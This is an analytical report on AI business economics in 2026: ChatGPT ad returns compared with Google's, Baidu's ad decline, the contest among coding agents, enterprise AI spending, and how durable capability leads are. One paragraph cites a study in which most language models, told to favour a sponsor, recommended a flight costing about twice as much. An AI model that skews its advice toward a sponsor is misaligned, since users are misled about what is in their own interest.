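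OpenAI announced on 31 August that ChatGPT ads had reached a run rate of $1 billion. By 24 September, advertisers in 63 countries could buy the ads, up from one country in April, according to *OpenAI's David Dugan says ChatGPT ads passed a $1bn run rate* (Rijo, 2026). New Street Research estimated that the number of advertisers grew from 20,000 at the end of August to 60,000 in early October.

In early December OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, said ChatGPT ads had reached an annualized run rate of $3 billion after Cyber Monday (30 November). The rate was $2 billion before the holiday season, according to EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026). Shops spend heavily on ads in late November, so $2 billion is the safer guide to the annualized rate in a normal month.

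This is very fast growth, but OpenAI told investors to expect more. Axios' *OpenAI projects $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030* (2026) reported forecasts of $2.5 billion in 2026, $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030. If the run rate rose steadily between the published figures, ads will have brought in a little under $1 billion by the end of 2026, less than half of that year's forecast.

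The 2030 figure is also hard to fit with outside forecasts. The advertising group WPP Media expects generative AI ads to earn $100 billion worldwide that year, with much of it going to OpenAI and Google, as Axios reported, while OpenAI's plan would take the entire amount.

### What advertisers got for their money

The best evidence on whether the ads work is a working paper by Maximilian Kaiser of the Vienna University of Economics and Business and Christian Schulze of the Frankfurt School of Finance & Management. The paper uses Google Analytics records from 1,898 online shops, covering nearly 10 billion visits between June 2025 and August 2026. Southern (2026), in *Google Search Ad Visits Out-Earned ChatGPT Ads In U.S.*, and several other trade journalists reported on it in November.

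Of the 387 sites examined, 102 had complete revenue data. In American traffic, a visit from a ChatGPT ad brought the shop $0.89 on average, compared with $2.45 for a visit from a Google search ad. ChatGPT ads brought in less because only 0.37% of visits ended in a sale, against 1.17% for Google. The average order, calculated from these figures, was larger for ChatGPT, at about $240 against $210.

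Advertisers were also paying more for the less valuable ChatGPT visits. The largest publicly known ChatGPT ad account paid $1.72 a click, so each dollar of advertising brought in $0.52 of sales. Each dollar spent on Google's ads brought in $3.40, which implies a price of about 72 cents a click. To match Google's return, a ChatGPT click would have to cost about 26 cents, according to Rijo's *ChatGPT ad visits earn shops $0.89 against $2.45 for Google search ads* (2026). *ChatGPT Ads underdeliver, OpenAI's ad revenue doesn't, and Claude has a twin* (Stacked Marketer, 2026) reports that one agency paid about $7 a click.

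idw's *ChatGPT-Werbung ist mehr als sechsmal weniger rentabel als Google-Anzeigen* (2026), a Frankfurt School press release, reports that 82% of the 102 advertisers had no sales from ChatGPT ads. This is the most quoted finding, but it is weaker than it sounds because many of the advertisers may have bought only a few clicks. At the average conversion rate of 0.37%, an advertiser with 50 clicks has an 83% chance of selling nothing, and even at Google's rate the chance would be 56%.

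The comparison may also be somewhat unfair to ChatGPT. The data end on 22 August, the same month OpenAI added bidding aimed at sales. Visit records can miss people who see a product in ChatGPT and buy it later through Google. Online shops also don't represent ChatGPT's advertisers well, since a language school or software company may earn years of subscription fees from one customer. OpenAI cites an online shop that earned three times what it spent on ads over 28 days, though OpenAI chose that example itself. These objections could narrow the gap, but they seem unlikely to account for all of a sixfold difference in return.

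Before ChatGPT launched ads, 2.21% of visits from its unpaid links ended in a sale, about six times the rate for its ads (von Hoffman, 2026, *ChatGPT's paid traffic is worth far less than Google's*). Adobe found that visits from AI services to American retailers produced 83% more revenue than other visits in September. On Cyber Monday, visits from AI services were 72% more likely to end in a sale (Southern, 2026, *Cyber Monday AI Visits Converted 72% Better Than Other Traffic*).

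Someone who follows a link after a long conversation has often already chosen a product, which probably explains most of this success. OpenAI gives these clicks away for free even though they are its most valuable, but if it charged for them, people would have less reason to trust its recommendations.

### What $100 billion would require

A run rate of $1 billion across about a billion weekly users is roughly $1 per user a year. At the November pace of $2 billion and 1.2 billion users, it is about $1.70. OpenAI is planning for 2.75 billion weekly users in 2030, so $100 billion would be about $36 per user.

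Google earns about 5 cents per search, based on its figure of 5 trillion searches a year, or slightly less because the number of searches has grown since it published that figure. If ChatGPT handles about 4.3 billion prompts a day, its ads earn roughly an eighth of a cent per prompt, a fortieth of what Google earns per search. The research firm eMarketer expects ChatGPT to earn 4.1 cents per query by 2030, which would nearly close the gap.

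The table breaks a ChatGPT user's advertising revenue into the same factors as a search engine's. The 1,300 prompts a year come from OpenAI's 2025 data, and $1.72 is the known price per click. The other numbers are guesses, chosen to reproduce today's revenue of about $1 and then to reach $36 in two different ways.

| | Today | More ads and clicks | Higher prices as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts per user a year | 1,300 | 1,300 | 1,300 |
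| Share with an ad | 5% | 40% | 20% |
| Clicks per ad shown | 1% | 4% | 2% |
| Price per click | $1.72 | $1.72 | $6.88 |
| Revenue per user | $1.12 | $36 | $36 |

The share of prompts with ads is hard to raise because most conversations have nothing to do with shopping. OpenAI's own research found that only 2.1% involve products people could buy, according to EMARKETER's *ChatGPT's influence on ecommerce sales is minimal*. Ads for services, software and travel would suit some other conversations, but putting ads on 40% of prompts would still mean showing them to many people who aren't looking to buy anything. Those people would click less, so raising the share of prompts with ads tends to lower the click rate.

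Shopping habits also still favour Google. Forrester's *GenAI Is Rebuilding Search, And Google is Still Winning* (2026) reports a February survey in which 71% of consumers had looked for products on Google in the past month and 26% had done so on ChatGPT.

The amount advertisers will pay for a click depends on the sales it brings in. To match the return they get on Google ads, a $6.88 click has to produce about $23 of sales. At $240 an order, that requires nearly 10% of visitors to buy. A $1.72 click requires only 2.4%, close to the rate for ChatGPT's unpaid links. OpenAI's plan is therefore much more plausible if it can make its ads as useful as its recommendations.

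If it can't, the price may fall as advertisers check their results. At 26 cents a click, revenue in the first column of the table would be 17 cents per user instead of $1.12. The run rate doubled after the period Kaiser and Schulze studied, which suggests that advertisers weren't leaving in large numbers, though spending by new advertisers trying the ads could have offset the loss of those who gave up.

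OpenAI could succeed on a smaller scale. It said in *Testing ads in ChatGPT* that ads would help pay for its free and low-cost versions. Kaiser and Schulze estimate that computing for a free user costs about $5 a year, so ads would cover that cost even if they brought in less than a seventh of the revenue per user in the 2030 plan.

Even the full $100 billion would be only 40% of what Google's search business earns now, so it wouldn't displace Google unless Google's revenue also fell. Southern (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Ads Vs. Google Search Ads* that revenue and survey data don't show how much ChatGPT ad spending came out of search budgets.

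### Taking a share of the sale

OpenAI could avoid the weakness of its ads by charging for completed purchases. In September 2025 it launched Instant Checkout, which let Americans buy from sellers on Etsy, a marketplace for handmade goods, without leaving ChatGPT. The seller paid OpenAI a small fee on each sale, so a click that led to no purchase cost the seller nothing.

But few shops adopted OpenAI's checkout, and in March 2026 the company went back to letting merchants use their own while it focused on helping people find products. That month a Walmart executive told Wired that shoppers were about three times as likely to complete a purchase if they clicked through to Walmart's site. Shops already have the customer's address and card details, and they want to sell a second item.

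At a 2% commission, users would also each have to spend $1,800 a year through ChatGPT for OpenAI to earn $36 a year per user. Agents that handle the whole purchase might make this more plausible, if shops allow them.

### Do people mind the ads?

OpenAI could raise its revenue quickly by showing more ads, but users might leave. The best experiment on this question was done on ordinary search. Sahni and Zhang (2020), in *Are Consumers Averse to Sponsored Messages?*, studied 3.3 million Americans on a widely used search engine that randomly split them into two groups. For two months, one group saw the usual page, while the other saw a page with some ads moved from the centre to the right-hand column, where people notice them less.

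The group with more prominent ads saw 20% more ads in the centre of the page and clicked on ads 4.2% more often. These users made 2.47% more searches than the other group, and the difference lasted after the experiment ended. If the ads had annoyed people, their searches should have fallen. The increase was larger among people who had earlier searched for a rival search engine and could presumably have switched easily.

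Sahni and Zhang think the ads gave people information that the ordinary results missed. A good new business starts low on the page because few other sites link to it, but it can buy an ad to be seen. The newest tenth of websites got 10% more traffic when ads were more prominent. Ads also helped more when the ordinary results were repetitive or seldom clicked.

The same could be true in a chatbot, which may also leave out new businesses. However, the experiment compared a page with ads to a page with slightly less prominent ads, so it provides little evidence about the effect of adding ads where there were none. Search users also expect to choose from a list. A chatbot gives one answer in one voice, as TechRepublic's *OpenAI Brings ChatGPT Ads to 31 European Countries* points out, so people may find it harder to separate advice from promotion.

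The evidence from chatbots is mixed. *Optimizing Monetization Strategies for Generative AI Firms* (2026) found that people accept ads as a compromise between a free service and a subscription, but that intrusive ads make them less willing to use the service. The study measured attitudes and intentions, which often differ from behavior. According to the app analytics firm Apptopia, the average daily user's time on ChatGPT fell from 25.2 to 20.6 minutes between early March and mid-May. That estimate has no comparison group, and Digiday found no direct link to the ads.

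Kaiser and Schulze had a better comparison because OpenAI introduced ads country by country and the European Union had none until 24 August. They compared the change in unpaid ChatGPT visits to online shops from countries that got ads with the change from the EU, using visits from Google's unpaid results to account for changes at each shop. They estimated that unpaid ChatGPT visits fell by 6% to 8% once ads appeared, and that the remaining visitors bought at the same rate as before.

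This doesn't mean that people used ChatGPT less. Some may have clicked the ad instead of a free link, as happened in Sahni and Zhang's experiment, where clicks on ordinary results fell by 0.78%. OpenAI could test this by comparing how often people return with and without ads, but it says only that its measures of trust and relevance have "remained strong".

Putting ads inside the answer would probably raise sales but put more of users' trust at risk. In *Just Ask for a Table*, Wu and colleagues told 23 language models to favour a sponsor's flight that cost about twice as much as the alternative, and most of them recommended it. So a company could easily sell its assistant's recommendations. But the researchers also found that users could defeat the sponsorship in twelve models with a short request for a table, and users who learned to do this would have good reason to distrust the assistant's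 other recommendations.

### Baidu's advertising decline

Baidu is the closest thing to a test of what happens when a search incumbent moves quickly to AI answers. It is the leading search engine in China, where Google withdrew its search service in 2010. Its quarterly results include the advertising revenue of its main business, in billions of yuan.

| Quarter | Advertising revenue | Change in a year |
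|---|---|---|
| First, 2024 | 17.0 | up 3% |
| Second, 2024 | 19.2 | down 2% |
| Third, 2024 | 18.8 | down 4% |
| Fourth, 2024 | 17.9 | down 7% |
| First, 2025 | 16.0 | down 6% |
| Second, 2025 | 16.2 | down 15% |
| Third, 2025 | 15.3 | down 18% |

Baidu's last total includes 2.8 billion yuan from newer AI products, such as chatbots that answer customers for a business, and revenue from these had more than tripled in a year. Revenue from its older kinds of advertising fell more than the total did, by about 30%.

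Baidu attributed the decline in its ad revenue to replacing lists of links with generated answers before it had worked out how to sell ads in them. The share of its mobile result pages containing AI-generated content rose from 35% in April 2025 to 64% in July. Its executives warned investors to expect lower revenue while they put users first. The timing supports Baidu's explanation, since the annual decline jumped from 6% to 15% in the quarter when the answers spread.

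Another possible explanation for Baidu's decline is that rival assistants took its searches. DeepSeek's chatbot became very popular in January 2025, and ByteDance's Doubao and Tencent's Yuanbao also won large audiences. But Baidu's decline was no steeper in the first quarter of 2025 than in the quarter before. This is only weak evidence against the explanation, because people may have needed some months to change their habits.

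Some of Baidu's problems are much older. Its advertising revenue in 2023 was only slightly higher than in 2018, because people in China increasingly searched inside apps such as Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok, and the shopping and lifestyle app Xiaohongshu. Baidu's search engine can't reach much of what those apps contain, and advertisers followed the users. A weak economy probably hurt too, but it can't be the main cause. Tencent's advertising revenue grew 21% in the third quarter of 2025, while Baidu's fell 18%.

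Baidu's results suggest that a search company can lose a lot of revenue by adding AI answers faster than it finds ads for them. They are weaker evidence about Google, which had ads in AI Overviews within about a year of launching them and can still search most of the open web that its users want. Google's search revenue is still growing, but growth slowed in 2026 as more people used AI Mode, so Google may have a milder form of Baidu's problem.

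## Who is winning in AI applications

Businesses usually pay for software by subscription or by use, so a firm that sells them AI applications doesn't need advertisers. The venture capital firm Menlo Ventures estimated in *2026* (2026) that by September companies were spending on AI applications at a rate of $77.3 billion a year, about four times the 2025 figure. Software development accounted for $34.0 billion of that, and the market leader in that category has changed twice since 2022.

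### From GitHub Copilot to Claude Code

GitHub Copilot went on sale in June 2022, five months before ChatGPT appeared. Microsoft owns GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code, and makes the popular code editor VS Code. Copilot worked inside the editor, using a model from OpenAI to suggest the next few lines as a programmer typed. Microsoft therefore had the model, the editor and the customers, and by October 2023 more than a million people were paying for Copilot.

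The start-up Anysphere released a rival editor, Cursor, in 2023. Microsoft lets anyone reuse most of VS Code's code, so Anysphere could build on it, and programmers could switch without learning an unfamiliar editor. Menlo's previous annual report (Tully, Redfern and colleagues, 2025) credits Cursor with beating Copilot to several features, such as edits across many files at once. Cursor also let customers choose their model, so they could use Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet as soon as it came out in June 2024. Copilot's users had to wait until GitHub began adding other companies' models that autumn. Cursor was earning $200 million a year before it hired its first salesperson for large companies.

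Microsoft's Copilot kept its lead at those large companies for longer. *Leaders, gainers and unexpected winners in the Enterprise AI arms race* (Wang, Kahl and Xu, 2026), a survey of 100 of them for the venture capital firm a16z, found that Copilot was still their leading coding tool in January 2026. But in an earlier a16z survey, Copilot's net promoter score, the percentage of enthusiasts minus the percentage of critics, fell by 48 points after developers tried Cursor. Some of Copilot's lead, like some of Google's over Bing, came from customers who hadn't tried the alternative.

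The model makers then entered the market. Anthropic made Claude Code generally available in May 2025, and OpenAI launched its Codex agent the same month. A programmer gives one of these agents a task, such as fixing a bug, and the agent reads the code, edits it, runs tests and tries again if they fail. An early mistake by the model can waste all the later steps, so the quality of the model began to matter more than that of the editor. Menlo dates the turning point to the release of Anthropic's Opus 4.5 model in November 2025. Agent traffic on the model marketplace OpenRouter tripled in the week after the release.

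The figures in the table are the companies' own announcements, with two exceptions. Cursor's 2026 revenue comes from a regulatory filing by its new owner, SpaceX, as reported in 凤凰网's *Cursor更名Grok Build* (2026), and the last row is Menlo's estimate.

| Date | Product | Size |
|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | GitHub Copilot | Over 1 million paying users |
| January 2025 | Cursor | $100 million run rate |
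| November 2025 | Cursor | Over $1 billion run rate |
| November 2025 | Claude Code | $1 billion run rate |
| January 2026 | GitHub Copilot | 4.7 million paying users |
| February 2026 | Claude Code | Over $2.5 billion run rate |
| 14 August to 30 September 2026 | Cursor | $608 million in revenue |
| September 2026 | Claude Code and Codex together | $24.0 billion a year |

Cursor's revenue over those seven weeks equals about $4.6 billion a year, more than four times its pace in November 2025. It still lost the lead, because Claude Code and Codex grew faster and took 70% of the market. Menlo estimates that 96% of coding spending goes to AI-native firms, which began with AI products. That leaves about $1.4 billion for older companies such as Microsoft. This estimate is plausible, because 4.7 million subscribers at GitHub's business price of $19 a month would bring in about $1.1 billion a year.

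Rojas (2026) argues in *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* that the leaders will be hard to displace because engineering teams build their tests and review procedures around one assistant. But Cursor's new version can import a customer's Claude Code settings and continue sessions started in Claude Code or Codex. The two earlier changes of leader also happened within a few years, though those customers presumably had habits too.

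### Buying from a competitor

Cursor bought most of its models from the companies that make Claude Code and Codex. Suppose a busy programmer's monthly AI use costs a lab $10 in computing, and the lab sells it to other firms for $25. An application firm that charges the programmer $30 has $5 left to pay its own staff. If the lab sells its own coding tool for $20, it has $10 left. The application firm can't match that price without losing $5 on every customer, even if its tool is better.

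The lab doesn't always gain from undercutting its customer, though. A programmer who uses the application firm's tool brings the lab $15, compared with $10 as a direct customer. But Cursor's users could choose among models. If only half of their work went to this lab, each would bring it $7.50, and the lab would earn more by winning them directly. The choice of models that attracted programmers to Cursor therefore also gave its suppliers a reason to compete with it.

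These prices are invented, but Cursor has had a similar problem. In June 2025 it replaced the fixed number of requests in its $20 plan with a usage allowance, charged at the model makers' prices. Some customers used up the allowance quickly and got unexpected bills, and in July the company apologised and offered refunds. At the time, Anthropic was including Claude Code in its fixed-price Claude subscriptions.

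An application firm can protect itself by developing its own model. Cursor released one in October 2025, and according to 观察者网's *美国企业开源模型账单，89%付给中国AI* (2026), Menlo's latest report describes it as built on a Chinese open model. American companies pay an average of about $0.13 per million tokens for open models and $0.70 for closed ones. In the example, if the application firm did half the work on its own model for $4, its costs would fall from $25 to $16.50. It could then match the lab's $20 price and have $3.50 left. Few firms can develop their own models yet. Only 10% of AI developers further train models for their own purposes, and nine in ten of those need outside help.

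A supplier can also refuse to sell. In June 2025 Anthropic cut off most of Windsurf's access to Claude after reports that OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf, another coding start-up. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, said it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.

Cursor faced a similar threat after SpaceX, which already owned Elon Musk's AI company xAI, bought Cursor's maker, Anysphere, on 14 August 2026 in a deal that valued the start-up at $60 billion. The purchase gave Cursor a supplier with no reason to squeeze it. Cursor was already offering Grok 4.5, which it had built with SpaceX's AI division in July, according to *OpenAI to stop supplying models to Cursor after SpaceX acquisition* (Constantin, 2026). But OpenAI's contract let it cancel after a change of owner, and it cancelled two weeks after the purchase.

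In *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX*, OpenAI proposed to stop supplying Cursor with its models on 12 November and said it would provide no future models before then. It said this was because Musk's companies had previously broken contracts, including OpenAI's own terms of service. That may well be sincere, but OpenAI also stood to win Codex customers if Cursor lost access to the models.

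On 30 November SpaceX changed Cursor's name to Grok Build. The product kept the harness that had made it popular (Bonifacic, 2026, *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified*), and it still offers models from Anthropic and Google. Two days later OpenAI dropped its plan to cut off Grok Build's access to its models (Reuters, 2026, *OpenAI Reverses Plan To Cut SpaceX-Owned Grok Build Access To Its Models*). The cutoff had never taken effect, and the new agreement covers OpenAI's GPT-6 models on undisclosed terms (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Reverses Course and Keeps Its Models in SpaceX's Grok Build*).

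OpenAI probably wanted the revenue, since its president had recently told staff to put near-term sales first. A supplier that needs sales can't easily give up a customer of Cursor's size. A smaller application firm with no model of its own would have much less bargaining power.

### Office software

Microsoft has a stronger position in office software than it ever had in coding. Microsoft 365 Copilot adds an AI assistant to Word, Excel, Outlook and Teams, and can draw on an employee's emails and files. In January 2026 Microsoft reported 15 million paid Copilot seats (one per employee), up more than 160% in a year. But businesses were paying for more than 450 million seats of the underlying office software, so only about 3% of those seats had Copilot a little over two years after its launch. At the list price of $30 a month, the 15 million Copilot seats would bring in $5.4 billion a year,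 though large customers often get discounts.

In the a16z survey, 65% of the large companies said they preferred an incumbent's AI product when one was available, because they trusted the supplier and the product fitted their systems and was easier to buy. Microsoft 365 Copilot was their leading chat assistant, although ChatGPT had closed much of the gap. This preference evidently helps Microsoft make sales, but it hasn't persuaded most customers to pay extra for every employee.

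Microsoft could include the full Copilot in every office subscription, as it bundled a media player with Windows when competing with RealNetworks. But each extra copy of a media player cost almost nothing, while an AI assistant uses computing power every time someone asks it a question. If each seat used $5 of computing a month, giving Copilot to all 450 million seats would cost $27 billion a year. As long as Microsoft charges separately for Copilot, an employer can keep Word and buy its assistant from another company.

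Menlo estimates that businesses spend $25.0 billion a year on chatbots and similar assistants, or $9.5 billion excluding the AI labs' own products. If both figures cover the same kinds of product, companies spend about $15.5 billion a year on assistants from the labs, more than on those from Microsoft and all other sellers combined.

### Medical notes and other specialist work

Medical start-ups, like coding start-ups, have to worry about the company that supplies their model. They also have to worry about the company that holds patients' records. In the United States that is often Epic, whose system runs in about four in ten hospitals.

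An AI scribe listens to the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts a note for the doctor to check. Tully and colleagues report that clinicians spend about an hour on documentation for every five hours of care, and that scribes can cut that time by more than half. Spending on scribes reached $600 million in 2025, 2.4 times the 2024 figure. The market leader was DAX Copilot from Nuance, which Microsoft bought in 2022, and its main challengers were the start-ups Abridge and Ambience.

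Every AI medical scribe has to work with records systems such as Epic's, because a note is of little use until it is in the patient's record. Epic made Abridge a partner in 2023, which helped Abridge reach large hospitals. In August 2025 Epic announced its own scribe, built with Microsoft's technology. Epic can put it on screens doctors already have open and sell it to hospitals that are already its customers. American rules against "information blocking" limit how much a records company can obstruct access to patient data, but they don't stop it from offering a cheaper or more convenient scribe. PitchBook's *2026 Artificial Intelligence Outlook* listed second-tier medical scribes among the overheated areas of AI investment.

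The market has kept growing since Epic entered it. Menlo's estimate of business spending on healthcare AI rose from about $1.5 billion in 2025 to $3.7 billion in 2026, though that total covers far more than scribes.

Incumbents also do well in other departments whose records they already hold. Menlo estimates that they receive 91% of AI spending in IT support, 88% in data science and 68% in human resources, all higher than the year before. SaaStr's *AI Spend Hit $177 Billion This Year* (2026) names ServiceNow as the leader in IT and Workday as the leader in human resources. Companies already run their support requests through ServiceNow and their personnel files through Workday.

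New firms do better where the work draws on information that no incumbent controls. Clay, a start-up that helps sales teams research possible customers, relies largely on websites, social media and email rather than the customer records in Salesforce. SaaStr names the start-ups Sierra and Decagon as the leaders in customer service, a $2.7 billion market.

The markets that incumbents lead are small, however. Companies spend $1.6 billion a year on AI for IT and $0.9 billion on AI for human resources. About $2.1 billion of that goes to incumbents, well under a tenth of what companies spend on Claude Code and Codex.

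### Who gets the money

Tully and colleagues estimated that start-ups took 63% of spending on AI applications in 2025, up from 36% in 2024. They surveyed 495 American decision-makers and combined the answers with their own estimates of companies' revenue.

Their total leaves out AI features that companies build into existing software, which makes the incumbents look weaker. Suppose start-ups earn $63 from AI applications and incumbents earn $37 from separate AI products. If the incumbents also earn $30 by adding AI to older products and raising the price, the start-ups' share is 48% rather than 63%. That $30 is hard to measure because customers aren't charged separately for the AI.

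"Start-up" is also a misleading word for companies as large as OpenAI and Anthropic. By spring 2026 the two took 89% of AI start-ups' revenue, according to The Information's *Anthropic and OpenAI’s Share of AI Startup Revenues Rises to 89%*. In Menlo's 2026 figures, Claude Code and Codex account for $24.0 billion of the application market and the labs' assistants for roughly $15.5 billion, so about half of application spending goes to products that the model makers sell themselves. This is bad for the many small firms that expected to build on other companies' models, but it is good evidence for the forecast that new firms will become dominant, at least in business software.

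The investors who publish these figures have money at stake. Menlo owns part of Anthropic, as its reports disclose, and has invested in several of the start-ups it praises in them. a16z discloses its investment in OpenAI and was an early investor in Cursor. Each firm's results favor the model company it has invested in. In December 2025 Menlo put Anthropic's share of business spending on models at 40% and OpenAI's at 27%. A month later a16z put OpenAI's share at about 56%.

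Different samples may explain much of that gap. a16z surveyed only very large companies and left out AI coding start-ups, which buy heavily from Anthropic, while Menlo also counted start-ups' applications. By September 2026, Menlo put Anthropic at 55% and OpenAI at 31%. Anthropic's total revenue was larger than OpenAI's in the third quarter, which supports Menlo's ranking but not its exact numbers.

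Zip, which sells software for managing company purchases, has less reason to favour any of these firms. AI providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Cursor and Sierra made up 8% of the spending in its data, according to The Information's *New Data Show Anthropic, OpenAI and Other Upstarts Are Eating into Software Budgets*.

Much of this money appears to be additional. For its 2026 survey, Menlo asked nearly 400 American decision-makers which budgets had paid for their increased AI spending. SaaStr reports that 55% came from new budgets, 22% from software budgets, and the rest from labour and other budgets. Of the 22 points from software, 13 went to incumbents that were turning their own subscriptions into AI products, and the other nine, worth $12.6 billion, went to AI-native firms. That $12.6 billion is about 2% of the $600 billion market for business software, and Menlo estimates that AI reduced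 the market's growth by about the same amount, from 13% to 11%.

Investors had feared much worse. Shares in 153 listed business software companies had fallen by an average of 23.8% by 10 April, according to 钛媒体's *2026企业软件AI发展趋势报告* (2026). A market that still grows by 11% hasn't been displaced, but the survey probably understates the older firms' losses. If a company buys Claude with money it would have spent on more Salesforce subscriptions next year, it may call that money a new budget because it had never spent it before.

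### Keeping agents out

An incumbent may also try to stop other companies' AI agents from using its service. In 2025 Salesforce changed the terms of its messaging service, Slack, to stop other firms' search tools from keeping lasting copies of customers' messages. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity over Comet, a browser whose built-in assistant can shop for users. An agent that goes straight to the right product may never show the shopper Amazon's search ads.

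In March 2026 a federal judge ordered Perplexity to keep its AI shopping agent out of customers' Amazon accounts. The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled that order on 4 August (Rijo, 2026, *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*). Amazon had relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US anti-hacking law that covers anyone who intentionally accesses a computer without permission, so the court had to decide who was accessing Amazon's computers.

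Comet runs on the shopper's own computer, like any other browser. When the shopper asks for a product, the assistant takes screenshots of the page and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which return instructions on where to click. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The judges concluded that the assistant is a tool and the shopper is the one who accesses Amazon. Amazon's claim under a similar California law failed for the same reason. The court said the order "would impair consumer choice and needlessly limit development of a nascent technology", according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides Against Amazon, Lifts Perplexity Ban* (2026).

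On 10 September the appeals court left its ruling in place, as MediaPost reported in *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to the lower court, so Amazon could still win on other grounds.

The ruling depends on the assistant working through a browser on the shopper's machine, so it might not protect an agent that logs in from its maker's servers. Amazon can still forbid agents in its terms of service and try to enforce those terms against its customers, or try technical barriers, as it did when it blocked Meta's agent Muse. But an agent that works through a shopper's own browser looks much like the shopper, and if Amazon suspends the account, it loses that person's orders.

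## Whether a lead in AI capability lasts and who can pay for it

Programmers moved from one coding tool to the next largely because the newer one gave them a better model or made better use of it. A developer whose models stayed well ahead of everyone else's could win customers the same way in many other markets, including search. But it would have to keep its lead for years and pay for the research and computing required.

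### Why the leader might pull away

*Concentrating Intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2024) sets out the main argument for market concentration. Training a model is a large fixed cost, while answering a question costs very little, so a developer with more customers has a lower cost per customer. The computing to train Google's Gemini Ultra, for example, cost an estimated $130 million in 2023. If a model costs $1 billion to train and $10 per customer to serve, a developer with 10 million customers has to charge each one $110 to break even, while a developer with 100 million has to charge only $20.

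A developer can also sell the same model in many markets. A start-up that trained a model only for coding would have to recover the whole cost from programmers. OpenAI can spread the cost across programmers, office workers and people who use ChatGPT to look things up.

Training has also become more expensive. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for the leading models had been roughly tripling each year. Suppose customers in a market together pay $100 a year more than it costs to serve them. If a competitive model costs $20 a year to develop, the market can support five developers, but if the cost rises to $60, it can support only one. Korinek and Vipra think this pressure helped push several smaller labs into deals with large companies in 2024. That March, for instance, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the start-up Inflection AI in a $650 million licensing deal.

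But if the $100 also grows to $300, the market still has room for five. Korinek and Vipra couldn't tell whether costs or markets would grow faster. In the first eight months of 2026, the combined run rate of OpenAI and Anthropic rose 3.5-fold, faster than the threefold yearly growth in training costs they cited. For now, the market seems able to support several developers.

The last part of the argument is what Korinek and Vipra call an intelligence feedback loop. Developers use their own models to write code and run experiments, so the lab with the best internal model may also make the fastest progress on the next one. Suppose the leader is three months of work ahead of its nearest rival. If AI lets the leader do two months' work every month and the rival only 1.8, the lead grows to 5.4 months of work in a year. If both labs do two months' work every month, the lead stays at three months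 of work, which the rival can do in six weeks. The loop therefore produces a dominant firm only if it helps the leader more than its rivals and progress doesn't get harder too quickly.

### How many months separate the developers

In September 2023 OpenAI's GPT-4 was clearly ahead of every other model. A year later, 14 companies had models that surpassed the original GPT-4, according to Korinek and Vipra. Elon Musk's xAI had reached the top three 17 months after its founding.

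Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. The table shows each time the top score passed to a different developer from April 2025 to March 2026, and the standings in October and November 2026. It uses each developer's best version, including expensive "Pro" versions.

| Date | Top model | Developer | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | o3 | OpenAI | 147.3 |
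| July 2025 | Grok 4 | xAI | 147.4 |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | OpenAI | 150.0 |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Google | 153.5 |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 Pro | OpenAI | 154.2 |
| February 2026 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Google | 156.6 |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | OpenAI | 157.7 |
| October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 | OpenAI and Anthropic | 169 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 174 |

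The lead changed hands six times in less than eleven months. GPT-5 held it for 103 days, Gemini 3 Pro for 23 and Gemini 3.1 Pro for 14. Some of the new leaders were statistically tied with the previous one, because the margins of error are several points wide.

Google's Gemini 4 Argon scored 166 in October, the closest Google had been to the top since February (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Anthropic's Fable 5.2 then set a record of 174 on 9 November (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in a later issue). The top score had risen by about two points a month since April. At that pace, Anthropic led GPT-6 Astra by a little over two months and Gemini by three to four months. This estimate is rough and leaves out OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2.

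Open models are further behind, by an average of three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. The gap is wider on some skills. By autumn 2026, open models trailed by six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven in a test of reading furniture assembly instructions. Britain's AI Security Institute had put the cybersecurity gap at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

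The average may make open models look better than they are. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compared scores on 17 tests. The gap was four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on tests with private ones, likely because developers can train their models on material resembling the public questions. Either way, if a developer stopped improving its models, free models would probably match them within a year.

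### Does revenue follow the best model?

OpenAI had the top score on Epoch's index from March until at least late May 2026. But its revenue grew 18% in the second quarter, to $6.7 billion, according to Dina, while Anthropic's grew 144% and overtook it. Businesses were buying coding agents, and Anthropic's models were especially good at coding. The index averages coding with many other skills, so the developer with the top score may not be the best at what customers most want to buy.

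Google Cloud's revenue doubled in the year to September, although Google's best model trailed its rivals' for much of that time. Google also rents computing power to companies that use other developers' models, so its sales depend less on having the best model.

A government can also take a leading product off the market. In June 2026 a US export-control directive forced Anthropic to withdraw its new Fable 5 from public access. While Fable 5 was unavailable, OpenAI introduced GPT-5.6 Sol to selected partners and announced a record score of 88.8 on a coding test, compared with 88.0 for its previous model (Buntz, 2026, *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record*).

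The best evidence that model quality matters for sales comes from OpenAI. Its annualized revenue stayed at about $50 billion from the end of September to the end of November, after growing nearly 50% in the previous quarter with help from new models and price cuts. Sources told the Wall Street Journal that growth stalled largely because GPT-6.2 had a disappointing debut and customers didn't increase their spending, according to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth*.

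The evidence covers only two months, and the explanation comes from unnamed insiders. But OpenAI's revenue didn't fall, so most customers apparently kept paying for its models after a weak release. A good model may win new spending quickly without taking much of a rival's existing business. If so, a firm would find it hard to dominate through a lead of only a few months.

### AI that speeds up AI research

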